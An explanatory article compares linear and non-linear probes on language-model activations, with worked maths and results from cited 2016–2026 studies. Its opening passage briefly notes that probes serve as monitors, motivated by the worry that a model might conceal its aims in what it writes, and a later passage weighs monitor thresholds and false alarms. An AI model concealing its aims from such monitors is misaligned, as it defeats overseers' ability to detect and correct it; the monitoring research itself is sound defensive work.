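# Simple supervised probes for language-model activations: logistic regression, PCA regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks compared

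## Probes, activations and how a probe is scored

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while reading it. The property can be almost anything a person can label, such as whether an email is spam or a sentence is grammatical. Researchers train the probe and leave the language model unchanged. Some use probes to learn what a model's internal numbers encode, and others use them to monitor the model. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) is motivated by the worry that a model might conceal its aims in what it writes, in which case a probe could catch what a reader of the output would miss.

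In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open-weight language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. When one number was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary digits, and the prompt included one worked example, the models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict which number was larger from the activations each model had computed by the end of the question. It was right on 93.5% to 98.9% of the mixed pairs not used in training.

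| Model | Spoken answer, one example | Probe | Spoken answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

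The gap between the first two columns is real, but the comparison is uneven because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs and the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always named the second number, and Llama-2-7B switched to naming the first when the researchers swapped the order of the numbers in the example. Some of the failure therefore has more to do with the format of the question than with numbers. The last column supports this, where spoken accuracy rose to between 84% and 96% after the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the same 8,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored higher than the probe.

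The results still support the narrower finding that, before any fine-tuning, a weighted sum of the activations could recover the answer in all seven models. Yuchi and colleagues say that their probes do not show whether a model uses this information when it answers.

### From text to activation to probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (Mistral-7B has 32). Each layer receives a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token and revises it using information from the tokens before it. The vector a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. In models the size of Mistral-7B, an activation has several thousand entries, and individual entries need not correspond to anything a person could name.

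The choice of token matters because information flows only forwards through the text. In "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", activations at the first numeral cannot encode the comparison because the second numeral comes later. Activations at the last token can draw on the whole question. Yuchi and colleagues therefore used the last token's activation for their comparison probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with a benchmark of 113 yes-or-no tasks on texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks include predicting whether a headline made the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball.

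The procedure is much the same in both studies:

1. Collect texts and give each one a label, 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
2. Run the language model on every text and store the last token's activation at one chosen layer. With $n$ texts and activations of length $d$, this gives a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from some of the rows.
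4. Score the classifier on the other rows.

When the classifier is a logistic regression, step 3 means finding a weight for each of the $d$ entries and one constant $b$. For an activation $a$ the probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $w \cdot a$ is the weighted sum of the entries and $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result serves as the estimated probability that the label is 1. Most of the computing goes into step 2. Yuchi and colleagues needed a few hours on a single graphics processor to extract the activations for their full dataset, and about 40 minutes to train and evaluate the probes for one model.

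Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Belinkov's review of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the approach to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and meaning.

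A probe, like a thermometer, must not disturb what it measures, so Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network. Their results also show why a probing study has to say which layer it used. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe after the first block of layers got 94% of validation images wrong, and a probe after the last block got 31% wrong. The error fell almost without interruption in between. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph, because it computes everything from the layer before, but it can make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the raw code of an image file. The code holds at least as much information, but a person would recognise the lion much faster from the picture.

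Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the language model, the data used to train the language model, and the data used to train and test the probe, so changing any of these can change the score.

### Training, validation and test sets

Step 4 of the procedure requires fresh rows because memorisation can be detected only by testing the probe on texts it did not train on. An activation has thousands of entries, so a linear probe has thousands of weights to adjust. If there are fewer training texts than weights, the probe can nearly always match every training label, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements taken in that situation would be meaningless.

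Researchers usually divide the labelled texts into three sets. They use the training set to fit the probe's weights, and the validation set to choose the layer, the type of classifier and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. They report the probe's score on the test set. The numerals study used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

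Validation and test texts need to be separate, even though the probe trains on neither, because choosing the probe that scores best on a set of texts is a way of fitting to that set. Suppose someone scores fifty worthless probes on the same 100 test texts, half of them positive. Each probe will get about 50 right, give or take five, and the best of the fifty will get about 61 right by luck. Reporting 61% as the chosen probe's accuracy would be a mistake, since it would get only about 50% on fresh texts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of this mistake in their own work, where they used average test scores to choose some of the settings of the specialised probes they were evaluating.

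Sometimes there is too little data to split into training, validation and test sets. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one positive example, and for their main results they fixed the hyperparameters in advance because they could not spare positives for validation.

Fresh texts of the same kind as the training texts are also a fairly easy test, and a probe's score on them doesn't show how well it will work on other kinds of text. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear regression probe to predict how large a number is. On Mistral-7B, its median error was about 2.3% when the numbers came from their own template questions and about 19% when they came from scientific papers. They attribute the smaller figure to overfitting to one very specific prompt format. Even within the template data, a probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on numbers in scientific notation.

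### AUC

The numerals study reports accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe's answer counts as "yes". Most comparisons of probes instead use AUC, which needs no threshold. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

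Take six test texts. The probe scores the three positives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives. The one at 0.6 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.7, and the one at 0.4 does likewise. So 7 of the 9 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. In general, with $n_+$ positives scored $s_i$ and $n_-$ negatives scored $t_j$,

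$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_i > t_j \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{number of ties})}{n_+ \, n_-}.$$

Accuracy on the same six texts is 4 out of 6 with a threshold of 0.5 and 5 out of 6 with a threshold of 0.35. Halving every score would lower accuracy at the 0.5 threshold to 3 out of 6, because every text would fall on the "no" side. The AUC would stay at 0.78, because the order of the scores would not change.

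AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positives above the threshold (the true positive rate) against the share of negatives above it (the false positive rate) as the threshold moves down from the top. In the example, the curve rises to 1/3 when the threshold passes 0.9, moves right by 1/3 at 0.7, rises to the top at 0.6 and 0.4, and then runs along the top to the right-hand edge. The area under it is 1/9 + 2/3, which is again 7/9.

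AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how well a probe works at the one threshold a monitor has to use. That threshold is usually strict, and the property the monitor looks for is usually rare. Suppose a probe catches 80% of bad texts while wrongly flagging 1% of good ones, and one text in a thousand is bad. Out of 100,000 texts, it will catch 80 of the 100 bad ones and raise 999 false alarms, about twelve for every true one. AUC does not reflect how rare the bad texts are. For this sort of use, Tyagi and Heimersheim also report the share of positives a probe catches when its threshold is set so that it flags only 1% of negatives.

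### Sparse autoencoders, and why simple probes serve as baselines

The best-known specialised competitor to a plain probe is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_W d_W.$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_W$ are the dictionary items, each a vector as long as the activation itself, $c$ is a constant vector, and the $z$'s are the amounts of each item used. The SAE learns the dictionary without labels. It is trained to reproduce many activations while keeping most of the $z$'s at zero. The size of the dictionary, $W$, is the SAE's width, and the average number of non-zero $z$'s is its L0. One SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, built for Google's Gemma-2-9B, has a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 408. Researchers call the dictionary items latents and hope that each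 one stands for a single concept. Another language model can often describe a latent in words from the texts on which it is active. Kantamneni and colleagues found one described as "mentions of living rooms", and this latent alone picked out English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. An SAE probe is a logistic regression on a chosen subset of latents instead of the raw activation.

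A result like that 0.99 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. SAEs are even harder to evaluate, because there is no independent list of the concepts a language model really uses, so developers can't check the dictionary against one. They have mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how closely they reproduce the original activation. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that a tool that truly helps people understand a model should also improve performance on some practical task that is hard to fake, and they chose probing as the task.

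The fair comparison for an SAE probe is a standard classifier trained on the same activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so they cannot contain information about a text that the activation lacks. Any advantage in prediction must come from how the latents arrange that information, which may let a probe find the relevant concept from fewer or poorer labels. That is a reasonable hope, and Kantamneni and colleagues set out to test it. If an SAE probe detects spam with an AUC of 0.95 and a logistic regression on the raw activations reaches 0.97, the SAE has not improved spam detection. It may still have provided a readable description of what the probe relies on, though that needs its own test.

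Comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline would make the method look better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues used five baseline probes, all applied directly to raw activations: logistic regression, PCA regression (logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

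## Linear probes: logistic regression and regression on principal components

Logistic regression and PCA regression both score an activation as $w \cdot a + b$ but choose the weights differently. The choice matters because an activation usually has more entries than the training set has texts, so many different weightings fit the labels equally well.

### The logistic objective

Let training text $i$ have activation $a_i$ and label $y_i$ (1 or 0), and let $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot a_i + b)$ be the probability that the probe gives it. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

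$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2 .$$

The sum over texts is the log loss. A positive text adds 0.01 if the probe gives it a 0.99 probability of being positive, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one. The sum over weights is the L2 penalty, and $C$ controls the balance between the two sums. A small $C$ makes the penalty stronger and keeps the weights small, while a large $C$ lets the probe fit its training labels closely. Kantamneni and colleagues chose $C$ separately for each dataset, and Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed it at 1.

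At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$w = C \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\, a_i .$$

The weight vector is therefore a sum of training activations, each multiplied by the error the probe makes on that text. A text contributes almost nothing if the probe classifies it correctly and confidently, and contributes most if it lies near the boundary or on the wrong side.

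The effect of a given $C$ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, the probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, and the penalty is then a quarter as large. Activation scale differs enormously between language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label. The average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Going by scale alone, $C = 1$ on the Gemma model is as permissive as $C = 400{,}000$ or more on the Llama model. The effect of $C$ also depends on the number of texts. Doubling the training set halves the penalty's relative importance, because the log loss is a sum over texts and the penalty is not.

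### Why the penalty is essential

A straight line can separate positives from negatives among three points on a plane, however they are labelled, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. This fails with four points, since no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. More generally, a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can separate $n$ points under every possible labelling when $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). This is because a boundary exists whenever a linear function can give every positive point a score of $+1$ and every negative point a score of $-1$. Finding such a function means solving $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant, and for points in general position a solution exists when there are at least as many unknowns as equations.

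Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained their probes on up to 1,024 texts, few enough for a linear probe to fit even random binary labels perfectly. This problem fades only gradually as texts are added. A linear probe can separate every possible labelling of 3,585 points in general position, and exactly half of all possible labellings of 7,170.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no solution on separable data. If some weights separate the classes, doubling them and the constant moves every $p_i$ closer to its label and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit. However, Sadeghi and Becker point out that as the penalty vanishes, a logistic probe on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the few texts nearest the gap determine this direction.

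The penalty gives the problem a single finite solution. Among the many weightings that fit the training labels, it favours those with small weights. With a large $C$, the probe will still fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. To fit a quirk of a handful of texts, a probe usually needs large weights on directions in which activations barely vary, and the penalty discourages these. A concept that moves activations a long way needs only small weights. Using the penalty therefore assumes that the useful information lies in directions where activations vary a good deal.

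### L1 and L2 penalties

The L1 penalty replaces the squares with absolute values, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_j |w_j|$. It leaves many weights at exactly zero, which the L2 penalty almost never does. The L2 penalty is nearly flat around zero, so a small enough nonzero weight almost always reduces the log loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The L1 penalty rises by $1/C$ per unit however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the log loss by more than $1/C$ per unit.

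Kantamneni and colleagues and Tyagi and Heimersheim all used an L2 penalty for logistic regression on raw activations and an L1 penalty for SAE probes. An L1 penalty suits SAE probes if only a few latents are relevant to a given concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim give this hypothesis as their reason for using it. The hypothesis is less plausible for raw activations, because a concept can lie along a direction that mixes thousands of entries.

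Rotating the axes can also change the L1 penalty, but not the L2 penalty. Ignoring the constants in front, the weights $(3, 4)$ have an L2 penalty of $9 + 16 = 25$ and an L1 penalty of 7. If we rotate the axes so that the same vector becomes $(5, 0)$, the L2 penalty is still 25 but the L1 penalty falls to 5. An L1 probe thus favours concepts that line up with the axes. This is reasonable when each axis is an SAE latent with its own meaning, but Kantamneni and colleagues think the individual entries of a raw activation are unlikely to be special in this way.

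### PCA regression step by step

PCA regression limits the probe by shortening the activations before fitting anything:

1. Average the training activations and subtract the average $\bar a$ from each.
2. Find the direction along which these centred activations vary most. This is the first principal component, a vector $v_1$ of length 1.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to $v_1$, and continue until there are $k$ components.
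4. Replace each activation with $k$ numbers, its coordinates $z_j = v_j \cdot (a - \bar a)$.
5. Fit a logistic regression to these $k$ numbers, without a penalty.

A new text's activation goes through the same subtraction and is projected onto the same $k$ components. The method is still a linear probe on the original activation, with weights $w = \beta_1 v_1 + \dots + \beta_k v_k$, where the $\beta$'s are the coefficients from step 5. However, $w$ must be a combination of the $k$ directions, which are chosen without using the labels.

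The number of components, $k$, limits overfitting as $C$ does in ordinary logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues never kept more than 100, so with 1,024 texts the final fit had at least ten labels for every number it estimated. When $k$ is close to the number of texts, the probe can again separate the labels perfectly, and the unpenalised weights then have no finite solution. For example, forty centred activations span at most 39 dimensions, and a probe that keeps all 39 components can separate any labelling with a flat boundary. Even with only 20 components, a random labelling of 40 texts is separable more often than not, and a labelling that reflects a real concept is easier to separate. When the labels are separable, the software stops after a set number of steps and returns whatever weights it has reached.

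### Shrinking components against dropping them

There is a version of the problem in which the relation between a penalty and PCA can be worked out exactly. Replace the log loss with the squared error, so that the probe minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

on centred activations and labels. This is ridge regression, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its penalty. Write the solution in terms of the principal components, and let $s_j^2$ be the sum of the squared coordinates of the training texts on component $j$, which is $n$ times the variance along it. The components are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into a separate one for each, with the solution

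$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\, y_i}{s_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda} \times (\text{the coefficient without a penalty}).$$

Ridge regression therefore multiplies every coefficient by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factor is smaller for components with less variance. PCA regression uses a factor of 1 for the components it keeps and 0 for the rest. With $\lambda = 10$, and with PCA keeping two components out of three:

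| $s_j^2$ | Ridge factor | PCA factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

These factors are exact for squared loss but only a guide for logistic loss. In logistic regression, texts near the boundary count for more, and which texts are near it depends on all the weights at once, so the problem doesn't split by component. On separable data, the unpenalized coefficients are infinite, so there are no finite values for the factors to scale. An L2 penalty still restricts the low-variance directions most, as PCA does, but the probe can use them if they help enough in fitting the labels.

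### When the concept lies along a low-variance direction

Suppose activations have two entries. The first is $10$ or $-10$ depending on the topic, and the second is $1$ for positive texts and $-1$ for negative ones. Topic and label are unrelated, so the four combinations $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(-10, 1)$ and $(-10, -1)$ are equally common. The variance is 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second, so the first principal component is the topic axis and accounts for 99% of the total variance. PCA regression with one component discards the second entry, which carries the label, and its AUC is 0.5. With 100 such texts and $\lambda = 10$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient on the second entry by $100/110$, or 0.91. Ridge regression and L2 logistic regression both still have an AUC of 1.

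Real language models contain something close to this. They often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text, and they can account for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. To test how much that component matters to a probe, they compared probes on the full activation, on the activation with the first component removed, and on the first component alone. They used four text-classification tasks (movie-review sentiment, news topic, product-review sentiment and emotion), with up to 2,000 training texts per class, and averaged the activations of each text's first 64 tokens.

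| Model | First component's share of variance | Accuracy, full activation | First component removed | First component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 38.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
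| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would average about 35% accuracy on these tasks, so in Qwen-2.5-7B the direction with 99.9% of the variance is nearly useless for them, while the remaining 0.1% is enough to reach the full 86%. The common rule of keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance would keep only that nearly useless direction in this model.

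The experiment tests PCA regression only indirectly. Delisle and Tan took their component from single-token activations on Wikipedia text, whereas PCA regression would compute its own components from the averaged activations of each task. One useless component among a hundred would also do little harm. PCA regression suffers when the concept lies in the later components it discards, and removing the first component can't show how often that happens.

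Not all probes have to deal with such a component. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, the massive values sit mainly at the first token, so a probe on the last token of a text avoids them. Leaving out the first token cut the component's share of the variance from about 97% to between 3% and 4% in these models, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first block of layers, 93% after the fourth and 64% after the last.

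The first principal component does carry information about some properties. Delisle and Tan fitted ridge regressions to predict properties of individual tokens, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the prediction accounts for. Removing the first component lowered $R^2$ for a token's position in the text from 0.97 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered $R^2$ for surprisal (how improbable the next token was under the model) from 0.55 to 0.19. A high-variance direction can therefore be irrelevant to sentiment but important for predicting another property, and PCA cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the labels.

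### Difference of means

The simplest way to get a linear probe without optimisation is to average the positive activations to get $\mu_+$, average the negative ones to get $\mu_-$, and use the difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ as the weights. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this a mass-mean probe and uses it to study how Llama-2 models represent the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan."

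Logistic regression gives the same direction when its penalty is very heavy. As $C$ approaches zero, the weights do too, and $p_i$ becomes the same for every text, namely the share of positives $\pi$. The error $y_i - p_i$ is then $1-\pi$ for each positive and $-\pi$ for each negative. Putting these into the earlier formula for $w$ gives

$$w \approx C\, n\, \pi (1-\pi)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

As $C$ grows, a logistic probe's direction therefore moves away from the difference of means and, if the classes are separable, towards the maximum-margin direction.

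Marks and Tegmark argue that this movement can turn the probe away from the concept's direction. In their hypothetical case, a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. As a numerical example, let truth add $(1, 0)$ to an activation and falsehood add $(-1, 0)$, and let the unrelated feature add $(2, 2)$ or $(-2, -2)$, equally often for true and false statements. The true statements then lie at $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and the false ones at $(1, 2)$ and $(-3, -2)$. The unrelated feature cancels in the averages, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$, exactly the direction of truth. But as a probe it has an AUC of only 0.75, because the true statement at $(-1, -2)$ scores below the false one at $(1, 2)$. The weights $(1, -1)$ cancel the unrelated feature in every text and have an AUC of 1. A lightly penalised logistic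 regression finds these weights, which point 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

$(1, 0)$ is the better answer for finding the direction a model uses to represent truth, and Marks and Tegmark report that their mean-difference directions influenced the models' outputs more than directions from other probes did. For predicting labels on more text of the same kind, $(1, -1)$ is better.

### Linear discriminant analysis

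Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version for that second purpose. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class averages:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Fisher published in 1936. It gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUC, and logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction. With real data, the two directions can differ because LDA estimates the class averages and covariance from every text, including those far from the boundary, which have almost no effect on logistic regression.

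With fewer texts than entries, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use a regularised form:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ swamps the covariance and gives the difference of means. In the example with truth and the unrelated feature, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(4+\lambda, -4)$, which separates the classes perfectly for any $\lambda$ below 4. The formula is also ridge regression in another guise. A ridge regression on the 0/1 labels, with an unpenalised constant, has exactly this direction once $\lambda$ is rescaled for the number of texts.

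Sadeghi and Becker computed $w_\lambda$ for 13 values of $\lambda$, plus the difference of means, on three models and two concepts. The concepts were whether an answer to a question is true and whether a Yelp review of a restaurant or shop is positive. In all six combinations of model and concept, the AUC on fresh texts peaked at 0.96 to 0.98, when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per entry. The difference of means, which leaves out the covariance, had a much lower AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. The study did not train logistic probes, so its figures apply to them only by analogy.

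*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares all three methods on one task, predicting how Llama-3.1-8B resolves a conflict between instructions. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected difference of means. The uncorrected difference of means barely beat a classifier that used only surface features of the prompts, which reached about 0.80. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between the difference of means and its corrected version, it averaged 0.02 in absolute value, close to the average of about 0.01 for two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. Between the corrected version and logistic regression, it was 0.30. In a space this large, very different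 weights can sort the same texts, which is a reason for caution in interpreting any one probe's direction.

The difference of means sometimes matches or beats logistic regression. On medical question answering with four models, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the two had similar AUCs in every style of writing except "note", where the difference of means was ahead by 0.07 on average. Its direction also varies less with the training data, because there is far less to estimate. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its data into halves by topic, computed a direction from each half and took the cosine between the two. For last-token activations on English text, the cosine was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic weights in one model,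 and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. The paper kept the penalty fixed throughout. A heavier penalty would probably have brought the logistic weights closer to the difference of means, since their direction approaches it as $C$ approaches zero.

### Cosine similarity to the class averages

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a related probe that compares an activation with each class average by cosine:

$$\text{score}(a) = \cos(a, \mu_+) - \cos(a, \mu_-) = \frac{1}{\lVert a \rVert}\; a \cdot \left( \frac{\mu_+}{\lVert \mu_+ \rVert} - \frac{\mu_-}{\lVert \mu_- \rVert} \right).$$

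The right-hand side is close to a linear probe, but its weighted sum is divided by the activation's length $\lVert a \rVert$. The weights are the difference between the class averages after each has been scaled to length 1. If the two averages have the same length and all the activations have the same length, the probe puts texts in the same order as the difference of means. Otherwise the order can change, because a longer activation needs a larger weighted sum to get the same score. The method has no penalty to set. It also does not account for covariance, so it has the same weakness as the difference of means when an unrelated feature overlaps with the concept.

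### What standardising changes

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe. They subtract each entry's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every entry varies by the same amount. Standardising does not change the predictions of a logistic regression without a penalty, or of LDA with an invertible covariance, because dividing an entry by 50 makes its weight 50 times larger.

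Standardising changes the fit when there is an L2 penalty, because the penalty then applies to the weights on the standardised entries. If entry $j$ has standard deviation $s_j$, the penalty on the original weights becomes $\sum_j s_j^2 w_j^2$ instead of $\sum_j w_j^2$. Weights on entries that barely vary are penalised less, and those on entries with massive values are penalised much more. Standardising also removes much of the difference in scale between models, so that $C = 1$ means something similar on Llama and on Gemma. However, it can magnify entries that contain little except noise.

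Standardising changes the components used in PCA regression. A single entry with enormous values can no longer dominate the first component, though a group of strongly correlated entries still can. Standardising also changes the difference of means. When it is computed on standardised entries and converted back to the original scale, its weight on entry $j$ is the difference in averages divided by $s_j^2$. This is roughly the weight LDA would give if it treated the entries as uncorrelated.

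Comparing directions therefore requires expressing them in the same coordinates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* does this by dividing each logistic weight by the standard deviation of its entry before computing cosines. The paper notes that standardising also changes how the penalty affects the choice of weights, and that the conversion does not undo this.

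## Non-linear probes: nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks

A probe that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries cannot detect some patterns. Suppose a language model reads two statements. One entry of its activation is $1$ if the first statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and another entry encodes the second statement in the same way. A researcher wants a probe for whether exactly one statement is true. The positives lie at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the negatives at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, an arrangement known as the exclusive-or pattern.

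A linear probe gives the positives the scores $b + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 - w_2)$, and the negatives $b + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 + w_2)$. Both classes are centred on $b$, so raising one positive's score lowers the other's by the same amount. Two of the four positive–negative pairs are therefore ranked correctly, counting a tie as half. The AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, so more data or a different penalty will not help.

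Each of the three non-linear methods can represent the pattern:

- **Nearest neighbours** needs a few training texts near every corner. A new text near $(1, -1)$ then has positives around it and gets a high score.
- **A decision tree** splits the texts on the first entry and then splits each half on the second. This gives four groups, one for each corner.
- **A small neural network** can compute $|x_1 - x_2| - 1$, which is $1$ at both positive corners and $-1$ at both negative ones.

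A later layer of the language model may also compute whether the statements differ and store the answer along a dedicated direction, in which case a linear probe on that layer is enough. A non-linear probe has an advantage only when the activation contains the information needed to work out the answer but does not represent the answer linearly, and when there are enough labelled texts to learn the pattern.

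### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbours probe has no weights to fit. It works as follows:

1. Store every training activation with its label.
2. For a new activation $a$, compute the distance to each stored activation, $\lVert a - a_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - a_{ij})^2}$.
3. Take the $k$ stored activations with the smallest distances.
4. Use the share of positives among them as the score.

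If $k = 5$ and four of the neighbours are positive, the score is 0.8. Only $k+1$ scores are possible, so ties are common, and the AUC formula counts each tie as half. With $k = 1$ every score is 0 or 1, and the AUC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A probe that gets 80% of positives and 90% of negatives right has an AUC of 0.85.

The number of neighbours, $k$, controls how closely the probe follows its training labels. With $k = 1$, it reproduces all of them, even random ones, because each training text is its own nearest neighbour. With $k$ equal to the number of training texts, every new text gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. Values in between average the labels of nearby texts, which smooths out wrong or unusual labels but blurs small clusters.

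### Which dimensions dominate a distance

Nearest neighbours doesn't weight entries by how useful they are for predicting the label. The squared distance is the sum of squared differences across entries, and for two randomly chosen texts the average squared difference in an entry is twice that entry's variance. An entry with 100 times the variance of another therefore contributes 100 times as much on average, whether or not it is related to the label.

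The harm depends on how many such entries there are. Suppose one entry is $1$ for positives and $-1$ for negatives, and a single irrelevant entry has a standard deviation of 10. Between texts of opposite classes, the label entry adds 4 to the squared distance and the irrelevant entry adds 200 on average. Nearest neighbours still works almost perfectly with 1,000 training texts, because they lie so densely along the irrelevant entry that some text of the right class is always very close. With ten independent irrelevant entries of that size, the 1,000 texts are spread thinly over ten dimensions. Even the nearest text is typically at a squared distance in the hundreds, so the label's contribution of 4 hardly matters, and the nearest neighbour has the right label only about 51% of the time. A lightly penalised logistic regression trained on the same texts puts its weight on the one useful entry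 and has an AUC of 1.

Activations can be very uneven in this way. Delisle and Tan found 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B in one direction, so all the other directions together make up a thousandth of the average squared distance. As the example shows, the probe can still work with one dominant direction if there are many texts along it, but it compares only texts that happen to match on that direction.

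If all 3,584 entries of an activation were independent and varied equally, nearest neighbours would have a different problem, because all texts would be almost equally far apart. The squared distances between texts would have a standard deviation of only 2.4% of their average, so a text's nearest neighbours would be only slightly closer than the rest.

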